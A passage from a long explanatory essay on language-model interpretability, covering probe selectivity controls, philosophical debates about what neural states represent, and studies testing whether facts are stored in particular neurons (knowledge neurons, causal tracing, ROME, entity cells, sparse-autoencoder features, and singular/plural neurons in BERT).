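| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do almost equally well on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on the meaningless task, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is present.

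The control is imperfect because success on random tags also depends on the model. A probe can memorize a tag for each word only if the activations reveal which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a method that probes a model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, making it by this measure the least selective method in the study. Other tests in the study suggested the opposite, and the paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode a random task.

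Selectivity is still a standard baseline, and Barez and colleagues present it as one in their 2026 review. Newer studies also design controls for specific shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, so they must have picked up something besides position. Their average lead was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

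### The frog and the plural

Even when a component passes all these tests, they may not determine what it represents. Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with the example of a frog. When a fly passes, an internal state becomes active and the frog snaps. That state might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. If an air-gun pellet activates the state, the frog has made a mistake under the first two interpretations but has represented the pellet correctly under the third.

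Correlation cannot settle what the state represents, because the state correlates with all three. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the general difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a horse in bad light triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. If a state's content is whatever causes it, this state means "dog or horse in bad light". The state is then correct in both cases, so error is impossible.

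Teleological theories explain what a state represents by what the state is for (see *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The frog's state exists because it helped earlier frogs to eat, so the frog is in error when it responds to a pellet. Fodor replied, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts, that if all and only the flies around a frog are small dark flying things, evolution cannot favour the content "fly" over "small dark flying thing". According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Karen Neander held that toads' perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, holds that no existing account solves the problem and offers another.

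Training can give a network's states their functions, as evolution does for animals. Landau and Keren note that Nicholas Shea's theory allows learning to do this. But BERT's training rewarded whatever helped it to predict hidden words (and, in a second task, to tell whether one sentence followed another). In "Carl cures ___ horses", a neuron that responds to plural nouns would help it to predict "these", and so would one that responds to words that often occur with plurals. The two nearly always occur together in ordinary text, so, as with the frog, function doesn't settle which of them the neuron represents.

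On the second reading, the neuron would still be a representation. Yetman imagines a translation program that groups words by shared pairs of letters, so that it translates the unfamiliar "kitty" as *chaton*, the French for "kitten". He argues that the program does represent its inputs, but in terms of letters, though some critics would call this only approximate retrieval. In the same way, a neuron could meet all of Harding's conditions for a pattern of word use, so showing that it represents something would not show that it represents grammar.

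### Separating contents that nearly always coincide

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If the ripe apples tend to be red and the unripe ones green, activity that represents colour will look as though it represents ripeness. The remedy is to use a variety that can be ripe while green. With s for ripeness, n for colour and r for the neural response, the measure to look at is

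I(s; r | n) / H(s | n),

the share of the remaining uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes once the colour is known. A response that tracks only colour scores zero. If colour always reveals ripeness, no uncertainty remains, the formula becomes 0/0, and observation cannot decide.

When two contents nearly always coincide, only the exceptions can show which one a component represents. Suppose that "plural" and "words that often occur with plurals" disagree in 100 of 10,000 sentences. A neuron that perfectly tracked the word pattern would still match "plural" in 99% of the sentences, failing only in those 100. A researcher should therefore build a test set out of exceptions. In "After many failures, Carl cures ___ horse", the noun is singular but "many" often accompanies plurals. An invented noun, as in "Carl cures ___ blickets", has not appeared with other words before. Because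 most English plurals end in "s", the neuron might instead be tracking spelling, so the set also needs phrases like "this lens" and "these oxen".

Interventions provide a second kind of evidence. If a neuron represents the plural in general, raising its activation in a singular sentence should push the model towards "are" and "they" as well as "these". If only "these" and "those" become more likely, the evidence supports a narrower interpretation of what the neuron represents. A lack of effect on verbs would be less conclusive, because the model might handle verbs through other components.

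The size of modern networks makes fresh test sentences especially important. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that opportunities for chance correlation increase with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared. Searching hundreds of thousands of neurons for the best match to "plural" could similarly turn up one that matches only by chance.

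Sometimes no experiment can determine which of two properties a component represents. If every intervention that changes the component's information about one property also changes its information about the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one it represents.

### Representations only where they explain

The philosopher Rosa Cao is less troubled by such cases. On her view, representational pragmatism, a state counts as a representation if researchers can pick it out repeatedly with some probe and can manipulate it to produce the effects expected from its supposed role. The second requirement excludes arbitrary collections of neurons that merely correlate with something. In a passage that Yetman quotes, Cao writes that the behaviour should change "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". The "hallucination neurons" in Gemma meet neither requirement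 well, because repeated searches found only partly overlapping sets and switching off the trivia neurons made the model less accurate.

In her 2025 doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Céline Budding uses Cao's account to decide when a pattern of activity in a language model is an explanatory representation. On this approach, a researcher posits a representation only where it explains something. A network trained on the board game Othello, which Yetman discusses, illustrates this. It learned from lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules, and 99.99% of its moves were legal. When researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. A memorized table of games might explain the first result but not the second, because it would have no entries for the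 omitted games. An internal record of the board would explain the second result.

A pragmatist can treat the plural neuron in the same way. "Plural" is the better description if it explains how the model handles "blickets" and "oxen", and the word pattern is better if the model fails on them. If both explain everything that researchers can observe, there may be nothing further to discover. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies class Cao as a pragmatist about vehicles as well as contents. On that view, which neurons count as the vehicle can also depend on the purpose of the explanation.

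The idea that content depends on researchers' explanatory interests is hard to accept in the case of frogs, whose internal states presumably had whatever content they have before any biologist studied them. It is easier to accept for neuron labels, which researchers invent for their own explanations. But it also limits how researchers can use those labels. If they call a neuron "plural" because the label lets them predict BERT's choice between "this" and "these", they cannot yet use it to explain the model's verbs.

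## Whether facts are stored in particular neurons

When BERT fills the gap in "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin", the answer must come from the model's weights, because the prompt doesn't supply it. In that sense the model as a whole stores the fact. The knowledge neuron thesis claims more narrowly that a few identifiable neurons, or the weights of one small part, store it. Storage also differs from representation. An activation can represent something, but it exists only while the model processes a text. A stored fact has to persist from one text to the next, and only weights do that. For a few neurons to store the capital of Ireland, their weights would have to determine whether the model answers "Dublin" or "Cork", and the model would have to draw the answer from them. Many components can influence the answer without storing it.

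### MLP layers as memories

The thesis grew out of a resemblance between two formulas. In the 2010s, researchers built networks with an explicit memory, which is a list of keys with a value attached to each. The network compares its input x with every key and returns an average of the values, in which the values of the best-matching keys count most. If the rows of K are the keys and the rows of V are the values, the output is

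memory(x) = softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V.

An MLP layer, leaving out its offsets, computes

MLP(x) = σ(x·Kᵀ)·V,

where each row of K holds one neuron's input weights and the matching row of V holds its output vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the only difference is the softmax, which makes the weights on the values add up to one.

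The resemblance holds for every MLP, even one with random weights, so it isn't enough to show that a model stores anything. Geva and colleagues therefore examined the keys and values of a trained model with 16 layers and 65,536 MLP neurons. They sampled 160 neurons, found the 25 passages that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted some pattern. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial (one neuron responded to passages ending in "substitutes"), while in the upper layers they were more often about a topic, such as television shows. Three passages out of 25 is a lenient standard, but that leniency doesn't explain the difference between layers as easily.

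To interpret the values, they compared each neuron's output vector with the vocabulary and noted which word it promoted most. They then checked whether this word came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. In the first ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of the neurons there. One of the clearest matches was a neuron that promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated it most, including one that read "owing in large".

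Single neurons rarely determined a prediction. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the word the layer promoted most was not the top word of any neuron in it. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was a very common word, such as "the" or "of", 60% of the time. So the study supports the idea that MLP layers record patterns, but gives little reason to expect a separate neuron for each fact.

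### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that store particular facts. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into several prompts with the last item missing. Their dataset covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with an average of almost nine prompt wordings per relation. They used a version of BERT with 36,864 MLP neurons.

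For each prompt they gave every neuron the attribution score α that Niu and colleagues later adopted. With a as the neuron's actual activation and P′ as the slope of the right answer's probability, they approximated the score in 20 equal steps:

α ≈ (a/20) Σₖ P′(ka/20), for k = 1 to 20.

They then kept the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of a fact, reasoning that different wordings share the fact but not the grammar or vocabulary. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, within their target range of two to five.

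When Dai and colleagues set the neurons selected for a fact to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29.03% on average, and when they doubled the activations it rose by 31.17%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect (−1.47% and −1.27%). The selected neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. In another test, the researchers erased the output vectors of the 20 neurons that turned up most often for places of birth. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the missing words, roughly doubled on places of birth and rose by 1.1% on other relations.

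They also tried to change facts. If t is the vocabulary vector of the old answer and t′ that of the new one, they replaced the output vector v of each selected neuron with

v′ = v − t + 8t′.

This made the new answer the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons.

Some early readers doubted, with good reason, that these results located any facts. After suppression the right answer kept about 71% of its probability on average, so the selected neurons cannot hold everything the model uses to produce it. Also, only the size and specificity of the drop are real findings. The attribution score is in effect the drop in probability from switching off one neuron, so switching off a set of high-scoring neurons should nearly always lower the probability.

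The editing result has a similar weakness. Adding the vector for "Paris" to the output of almost any active neuron should make "Paris" more likely, because the model chooses a word by comparing its final vector with each word's vector. The effect should be especially strong in the upper layers, where most of the selected neurons were. Random neurons are a poor control, since many of them will be nearly inactive on the prompt, and changing the output vector of a nearly inactive neuron has little effect. A better control would use neurons that are just as active but have low attribution scores.

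Dai and colleagues' best reply is a test on texts they collected from the web. When "Dublin" was hidden, the neurons they had identified for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but 1.27 on a sentence calling Dublin Ireland's "most iconic destination". These neurons therefore respond to more than the names "Dublin" and "Ireland". But Dai and colleagues had selected them with prompts about Ireland and capitals, and any neuron selected that way would probably respond less when the text doesn't mention a capital, whether or not it stores the fact.

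### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the question from whole layers instead of single neurons. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

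1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The indirect effect of that state is the part of the lost probability that it brings back:

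IE = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states had a large effect in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. It also had a large effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt.

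The noise removes information about which landmark the prompt mentions, so a restored state could instead help just by identifying the landmark, without containing "Seattle". Meng and colleagues also restored early states while holding the later MLP layers at the subject to their corrupted outputs, and the early states lost most of their effect. So the answer depends on how the middle MLP layers process the subject. They may retrieve its city, or they may finish identifying what "Space Needle" refers to.

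The second half of the study tried to write new facts into one of these layers. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the matrix W of the layer's output weights as a memory, in which a key k retrieves the value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds a key k\* for the subject by averaging the layer's neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle" over texts with different random openings.
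2. It searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its continuations of "Space Needle is a" about the same.
3. It changes the weights to Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*) and C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia.

Multiplying the new matrix by the key gives Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the key for the Space Needle now retrieves the new value. Including the matrix C in the update keeps changes to the values retrieved by other keys as small as possible.

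On a test set of false facts, the edits made the new answer more probable than the original in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the original answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. Edits in the style of Dai and colleagues had little effect in GPT-2 XL, where the new answer was more probable than the original in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit.

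ROME provides little evidence about individual neurons, although people often cite it as support for knowledge neurons. Its third step adds a multiple of the same vector, Λ, to the output vectors of potentially all the neurons in the layer, so its success would show at most that the layer stores the fact.

### From editing to storage

Meng and colleagues presented the edits as a way to confirm that facts "are indeed stored" in the MLP layers that causal tracing had picked out. Written out, the inference has two premises:

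1. Changing the weights in one place makes the model give a new answer about a fact, in various wordings, while leaving other answers alone.
2. A change in one place can have this effect only if the model stored the fact there.
3. Therefore, the model stored the fact there.

ROME provides good evidence for the first premise. The second is doubtful even in everyday cases. For example, a post office can redirect a letter by changing its forwarding list, even though the original address is on the envelope.

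Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the premise on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 facts that the model already completed correctly and ran both causal tracing and ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its usual target, and more than 96% at every other layer except the last one tested. If an edit could work only where the model had stored the fact, GPT-J would have to store each of these facts at nearly every layer tested. Causal tracing suggested that storage was less even, with many facts located outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers normally edit.

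A defender could weaken the second premise and say only that edits work better where the model stores the fact. But at layer 6 the correlation between the tracing effect for a fact and the success of editing it was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in success each factor explained:

| Used to predict ROME's success | Share of variation explained |
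| --- | --- |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

ROME works almost perfectly at every layer except the last, so there is little variation left for tracing to explain, and the contrast with the last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and with different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added only about three even when they redesigned the edit to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible.

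Meng and colleagues had found that editing and tracing agreed when they compared averages over many facts. On average, middle layers can be good places to edit and have large tracing effects, even if tracing doesn't indicate the best layer to edit for any particular fact. Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows only where a fact could be stored, and the second premise fails.

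Hase and colleagues removed one popular argument for the claim that MLP layers store facts, but they did not refute the claim itself. They studied short English prompts and fairly small models, and they still think causal tracing reveals where a model carries factual information while it runs.

Two later studies weaken the argument further. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that intervening on a direction in activation space can change a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as if the researchers had altered the representation the model usually uses. They connect this to rank-one edits like ROME's and offer it as an explanation of the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given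 location and found that such edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model for the target behaviour. They conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, because facts, like attention heads, can have backups. According to *Knowledge Localization* (2024), several neurons sometimes encode the same fact redundantly. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes two benchmarks on which integrated gradients, the technique behind Dai and colleagues' score, was good at locating memorized text. But the neurons that attribution methods found tended to matter for other memorized texts too.

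Practical work has continued to assume that specific neurons store each fact. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), for example, starts from this hypothesis, ranks neurons by their contribution to the answer and edits the weights of the top ones. Such a method can be useful even if the hypothesis is false, because editing neurons can change an answer even if they don't store the fact.

### Storing, routing, amplifying and giving access

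A neuron could score highly on attribution and change the answer when researchers switch it off in at least four situations:

- It stores the fact, so that its weights supply the link between "capital of Ireland" and "Dublin".
- It amplifies the answer, adding to the score of "Dublin" after other components have supplied it.
- It routes information, which means that it affects how much different sources contribute to the prediction, for many facts alike.
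- It gives access to the fact by identifying Ireland, after which other components supply what the model has learned about the country.

Switching off the neuron and testing the model on other facts would help to tell these apart. If the neuron stores only the capital, the model should still name Ireland's currency and France's capital. If it gives access to facts about Ireland, the model should do worse on all of them, and if it routes information, the model should also do worse on many unrelated predictions. An amplifier would be harder to distinguish from a store because it could also be specific to "Dublin", but it should not be able to produce the answer when the incoming vector contains no trace of it. Dai and colleagues compared facts by relation and found little overlap between the neurons for different relations, which is evidence against general routing in BERT. They did not report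 a similar comparison by subject.

Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about what such neurons do. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined the 3,072 neurons in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 MLP layers and identified 27 of them as a shared routing system. Seven are active on most ordinary text. The other 20 act when the next word is hard to predict, mostly by favouring common function words or suppressing unsuitable candidates.

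Balogh then computed attribution scores for 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt belonged to the set of 27, about forty times the 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh acknowledges that this comparison overstates the significance of the overlap, because attribution favours influential neurons and the routing neurons are influential by definition. Eight of the same neurons also appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. This is stronger evidence against fact storage, because if neurons stored individual facts, the top neurons for a question about Paris should differ from those for one about Jupiter.

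Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, with a clear rise in 17 of the 20 cases. Balogh infers that these neurons push the model towards common words and partly hide an answer that is already present, rather than storing the answers. A separate test partly supports this. Balogh added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 other neurons in the layer for 160 factual prompts, and the right answer reached the top ten in only 18 cases, none of them among the 15 questions about capitals. The successes included heavily constrained phrases such as "300,000 km per", which continues with "second". So this layer seems mainly to adjust answers that arrive from earlier in the network.

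The rise of eight points does not fit easily with Dai and colleagues' formula, under which switching off a neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability of the answer. Either Balogh's ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or the 20 neurons interact so strongly that removing them together reverses the effect of removing one. Dai and colleagues' rule would never have selected neurons with negative scores, so if Balogh's ranking included them, the test has less bearing on Dai and colleagues' claim. Balogh also took the top 20 neurons for a single prompt, without checking which ones recurred across rewordings of the same fact.

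The label "routing" also needs support. Balogh's description resembles a computer program with an "exception handler", but switching off the neuron that best indicates when this handler is active changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%, so that neuron has almost no causal role. Balogh therefore calls the program diagnostic rather than causal. The evidence supports the somewhat weaker claim that a group of neurons has a shared influence on many predictions.

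Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found much more specific neurons at the other end of a network. They looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other named thing. For each of 200 well-known names they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as z, its distance from the neuron's average on general prompts, measured in standard deviations, and ranked the neurons by

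S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when a neuron responds strongly to the name whatever the prompt asks about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model with 28 layers, the best neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names.

Yona and colleagues tested whether a neuron mattered by multiplying its activation by progressively lower numbers, down to −3. For the Obama neuron, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 substantially affected recall of their own entity without disrupting the model. They treat this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall. But multiplying by −3 reverses and triples the vector a neuron contributes instead of just removing it, and this could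 erase information that other neurons supplied.

The reverse test is more impressive. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average internal state of many entities, and then set one neuron to a value typical of the missing name. They counted a success if the start of the right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the right neuron succeeded 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's neuron succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did leaving the average state unchanged. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from the average, and acknowledge that this may make the result look too good.

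A single early neuron is unlikely to store all these answers. Its output vector is the same whether the question is about Obama's wife or his birthplace, so later components must turn that vector into the right reply. Yona and colleagues therefore describe such neurons as giving access to facts stored elsewhere. Some neurons also respond to more than one entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. Both pairs end in the same word, and the method measures activation at the end of the name, so some neurons may respond to a word more than to an entity. That is a harder explanation to apply to the FBI neuron, which also responded to the agency's full name, or the Paris neuron, which responded to "Paris" in several scripts.

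The results also depend heavily on the model. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 names, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. The effects were weaker in five other models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 40 cells each passed the suppression test, but only five of those also passed the activation test. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 passed both, but suppressing a cell also affected the control entity.

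The studies conflict less than their descriptions of knowledge neurons suggest, because they examined different parts of different models:

| Study | Model and location | What the evidence best supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dai and colleagues | BERT, mostly upper layers | Selective influence on facts, which could come from storing or amplifying |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, middle layers | Processing of the subject that recall depends on, and layers that can hold new facts |
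| Balogh | GPT-2 Small, last layer | Amplifying and suppressing answers, with some neurons shared by many prompts |
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, first six layers | Access to facts about an entity |

One network could do all of this in sequence, with early neurons identifying the subject, middle layers supplying its properties, and the last layer adjusting the result. Balogh allows for something similar, since earlier research had found that middle MLP layers promote correct answers. But none of these studies tested the whole sequence in one model. BERT is especially hard to fit into this sequence because it uses text on both sides of the gap, and Balogh leaves open whether Dai and colleagues' neurons store facts in BERT. The lack of overlap between relations in BERT suggests that these neurons at least differ from the widely shared ones in GPT-2 Small.

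### Features or neurons

Individual neurons may also be the wrong unit. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should study facts through features, the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Part of their argument is that the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has about 240,000 MLP neurons and trained on roughly two trillion tokens, probably stores more facts than it has neurons, so some neurons must help store several facts. Not every fact could then have its own neuron, but each could still have a distinctive set of four or five, because there are vastly more possible sets than neurons.

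Their experiments provide stronger evidence. They switched off features and neurons associated with particular facts in two Gemma 2 models and measured the relative drop in the probability of the right answer. Switching off features taken from the residual stream after an MLP layer lowered this probability by about 85%, nearly twice the drop for neurons. Switching off only the most active of these features lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times the drop for a single neuron. Features also stayed mostly inactive on unrelated facts, whereas neurons activated even when none of the relevant facts was present.

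The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the residual stream after an MLP layer contains the contributions of all earlier layers, while a neuron contributes only its own output. But features taken from the MLP activations alone did almost as well, so this cannot explain the whole advantage. Chen and colleagues also report that features were about four times as interpretable as neurons. That result depends on automatic scoring by a language model, and this kind of method has also given good scores to features of random networks. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the gap is small. This fits with Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons can give equally sparse descriptions of a model's behaviour.

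Features may be the better unit for tracking a fact through a model, but they do not show where the model stores it. A feature is active only while the model is processing text. If a feature is active whenever the model is about to answer "Dublin", some set of weights must produce that activity, and those weights may belong to many neurons in many layers.

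## Whether the stored patterns amount to knowledge

Even if a few neurons did store whatever BERT uses to answer "Dublin", they might store only a tendency to produce "Dublin" after certain words, not the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP neurons store such tendencies, which they call "token expression patterns", and that these patterns are not knowledge of either facts or grammar. They studied BERT, two sizes of GPT-2, and LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. These models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones may behave differently. For example, switching off the neurons they identified had a weaker effect in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2, which they attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger network.

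### The singular and plural neurons

Niu and colleagues first applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar instead of facts. They used a BLiMP set in which the determiner is the missing word, as in "Carl cures ___ horses". Its 1,000 sentence pairs contain 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those". They put each combination into all 1,000 sentences to vary the context while keeping the two words the same, and looked for neurons that scored highly across most of those sentences.

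Neuron 1094 in layer 9 of BERT appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Its singular counterpart, neuron 2096 in layer 10, was less reliable, appearing for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that" (88% and 81% in the paper's appendix), and for none with a plural. Another neuron, in layer 11, appeared for 92% and 90% of the singular combinations, but it also had very high scores in 3% of the combinations with "these". Niu and colleagues left it out because it did not separate singular from plural well, so the choice of the final pair depended on their judgement as well as on the search.

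They then set each neuron's activation to zero. With the plural neuron off, all the plural words they tested became less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which they had not used in the search. Most singular words became more likely, and words that go with either singular or plural nouns mostly changed little. They give exact figures for the four demonstratives, dividing each change by the smaller of the probabilities before and after. Converted to ordinary ratios, "this" became about 4.2 times as likely and "that" 3.1 times, while "these" fell to 45% of its original probability and "those" to 39%. Suppressing the singular neuron had roughly the opposite effect, but weaker. Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT detects plurals more easily because its tokenizer often splits off their endings.

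The word "scattered" also became significantly less likely without the plural neuron. English grammar allows "scattered" with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but its meaning makes it more common with plurals. The probabilities of other words with a similar bias, such as "all", "unified" and "sole", shifted by smaller amounts. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks how often words occur together, not the rule of agreement. On their conference poster, they say outright that the two neurons are not grammatical-number neurons.

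This inference is weaker than it looks, because grammatical number helps to predict many words that the agreement rule does not cover. Suppose that "scattered" fills the gap ten times in 10,000 before a plural noun and once in 10,000 before a singular one. A model that has detected a plural noun should give "scattered" the first probability. If it loses that information and treats singular and plural as equally likely, the probability should fall to about 5.5 in 10,000. "Scattered" would therefore become less likely even if the neuron represented grammatical number perfectly. The side effect is evidence against the neuron containing only the rule, but not against its representing the plural.

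Other results in the study are more useful for choosing the neuron's label. The search found the same plural neuron with three related BLiMP sets. One puts an adjective between determiner and noun ("these gray books"), one uses irregular plurals such as "oases", and one does both. The neuron therefore doesn't depend on the two words being adjacent, or simply on regular endings. But when the noun was the missing word, the search returned around thirty neurons each for singular and plural, and the plural neuron was not among them. It was also not among the neurons for verbs or for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves". "Neuron for plural words before a noun" would fit these results better than "plural neuron".

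### How similar are facts and grammar?

Niu and colleagues also wanted to compare how localised facts and grammar are. Dai and colleagues' neuron counts depend on arbitrary thresholds, so they added a measure that has none. It treats the attribution scores for one prompt as a vector with one entry per neuron, scales every vector to length one, and makes the n vectors the columns of a matrix. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of that matrix, the measure is

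R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1).

Small cases are easy to work out by hand, because σ₁² is also the largest eigenvalue of the table of dot products between the scaled vectors. With two prompts and two neurons, scores of (3, 4) and (4, 3) scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For two vectors, the largest eigenvalue is one plus the absolute value of the dot product, here 1.96, so R² = 0.96. If the scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot product and R² are both zero.

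If a third prompt is added and the scores are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the largest eigenvalue is 2, because two vectors coincide and the third is at right angles to them. R² is then (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. But three unit vectors that each have a dot product of 0.5 with the others also give a largest eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and so the same R². A middling R² can therefore mean either that some prompts share a pattern exactly while others don't, or that all of them are moderately alike.

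More importantly, R² measures how consistent the attribution pattern is from one prompt to the next, which is only part of what "localised" suggests. It does not measure how few neurons matter. If two prompts both give a pair of neurons the scores (1, 1), R² is 1 even though the attribution is spread evenly over both neurons.

On this measure, agreement between determiners and nouns falls within the range for facts in BERT, but not in every model:

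| Model | R² for agreement | R² for factual relations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

In GPT-2, every agreement set scored lower than every factual relation. (The ranges are safer to use than the scores of single relations. In the full results for BERT and GPT-2, the relation names and the neuron counts both run in alphabetical order, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless someone sorted the columns separately.)

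The neurons for facts and for grammar were mostly in the same top layers of BERT, contrary to earlier claims that syntax is located lower than meaning. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, however, did show a difference. Averaged over many facts, the MLP layers had their main effect earlier than attention, as Meng and colleagues had reported. Niu and colleagues found no such division for determiners, and for verbs the MLP layers had their peak effect later than attention. They point out that many individual facts don't show the division either, but the averages still give some reason to doubt that one mechanism handles both facts and grammar.

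### Edits that do not carry over

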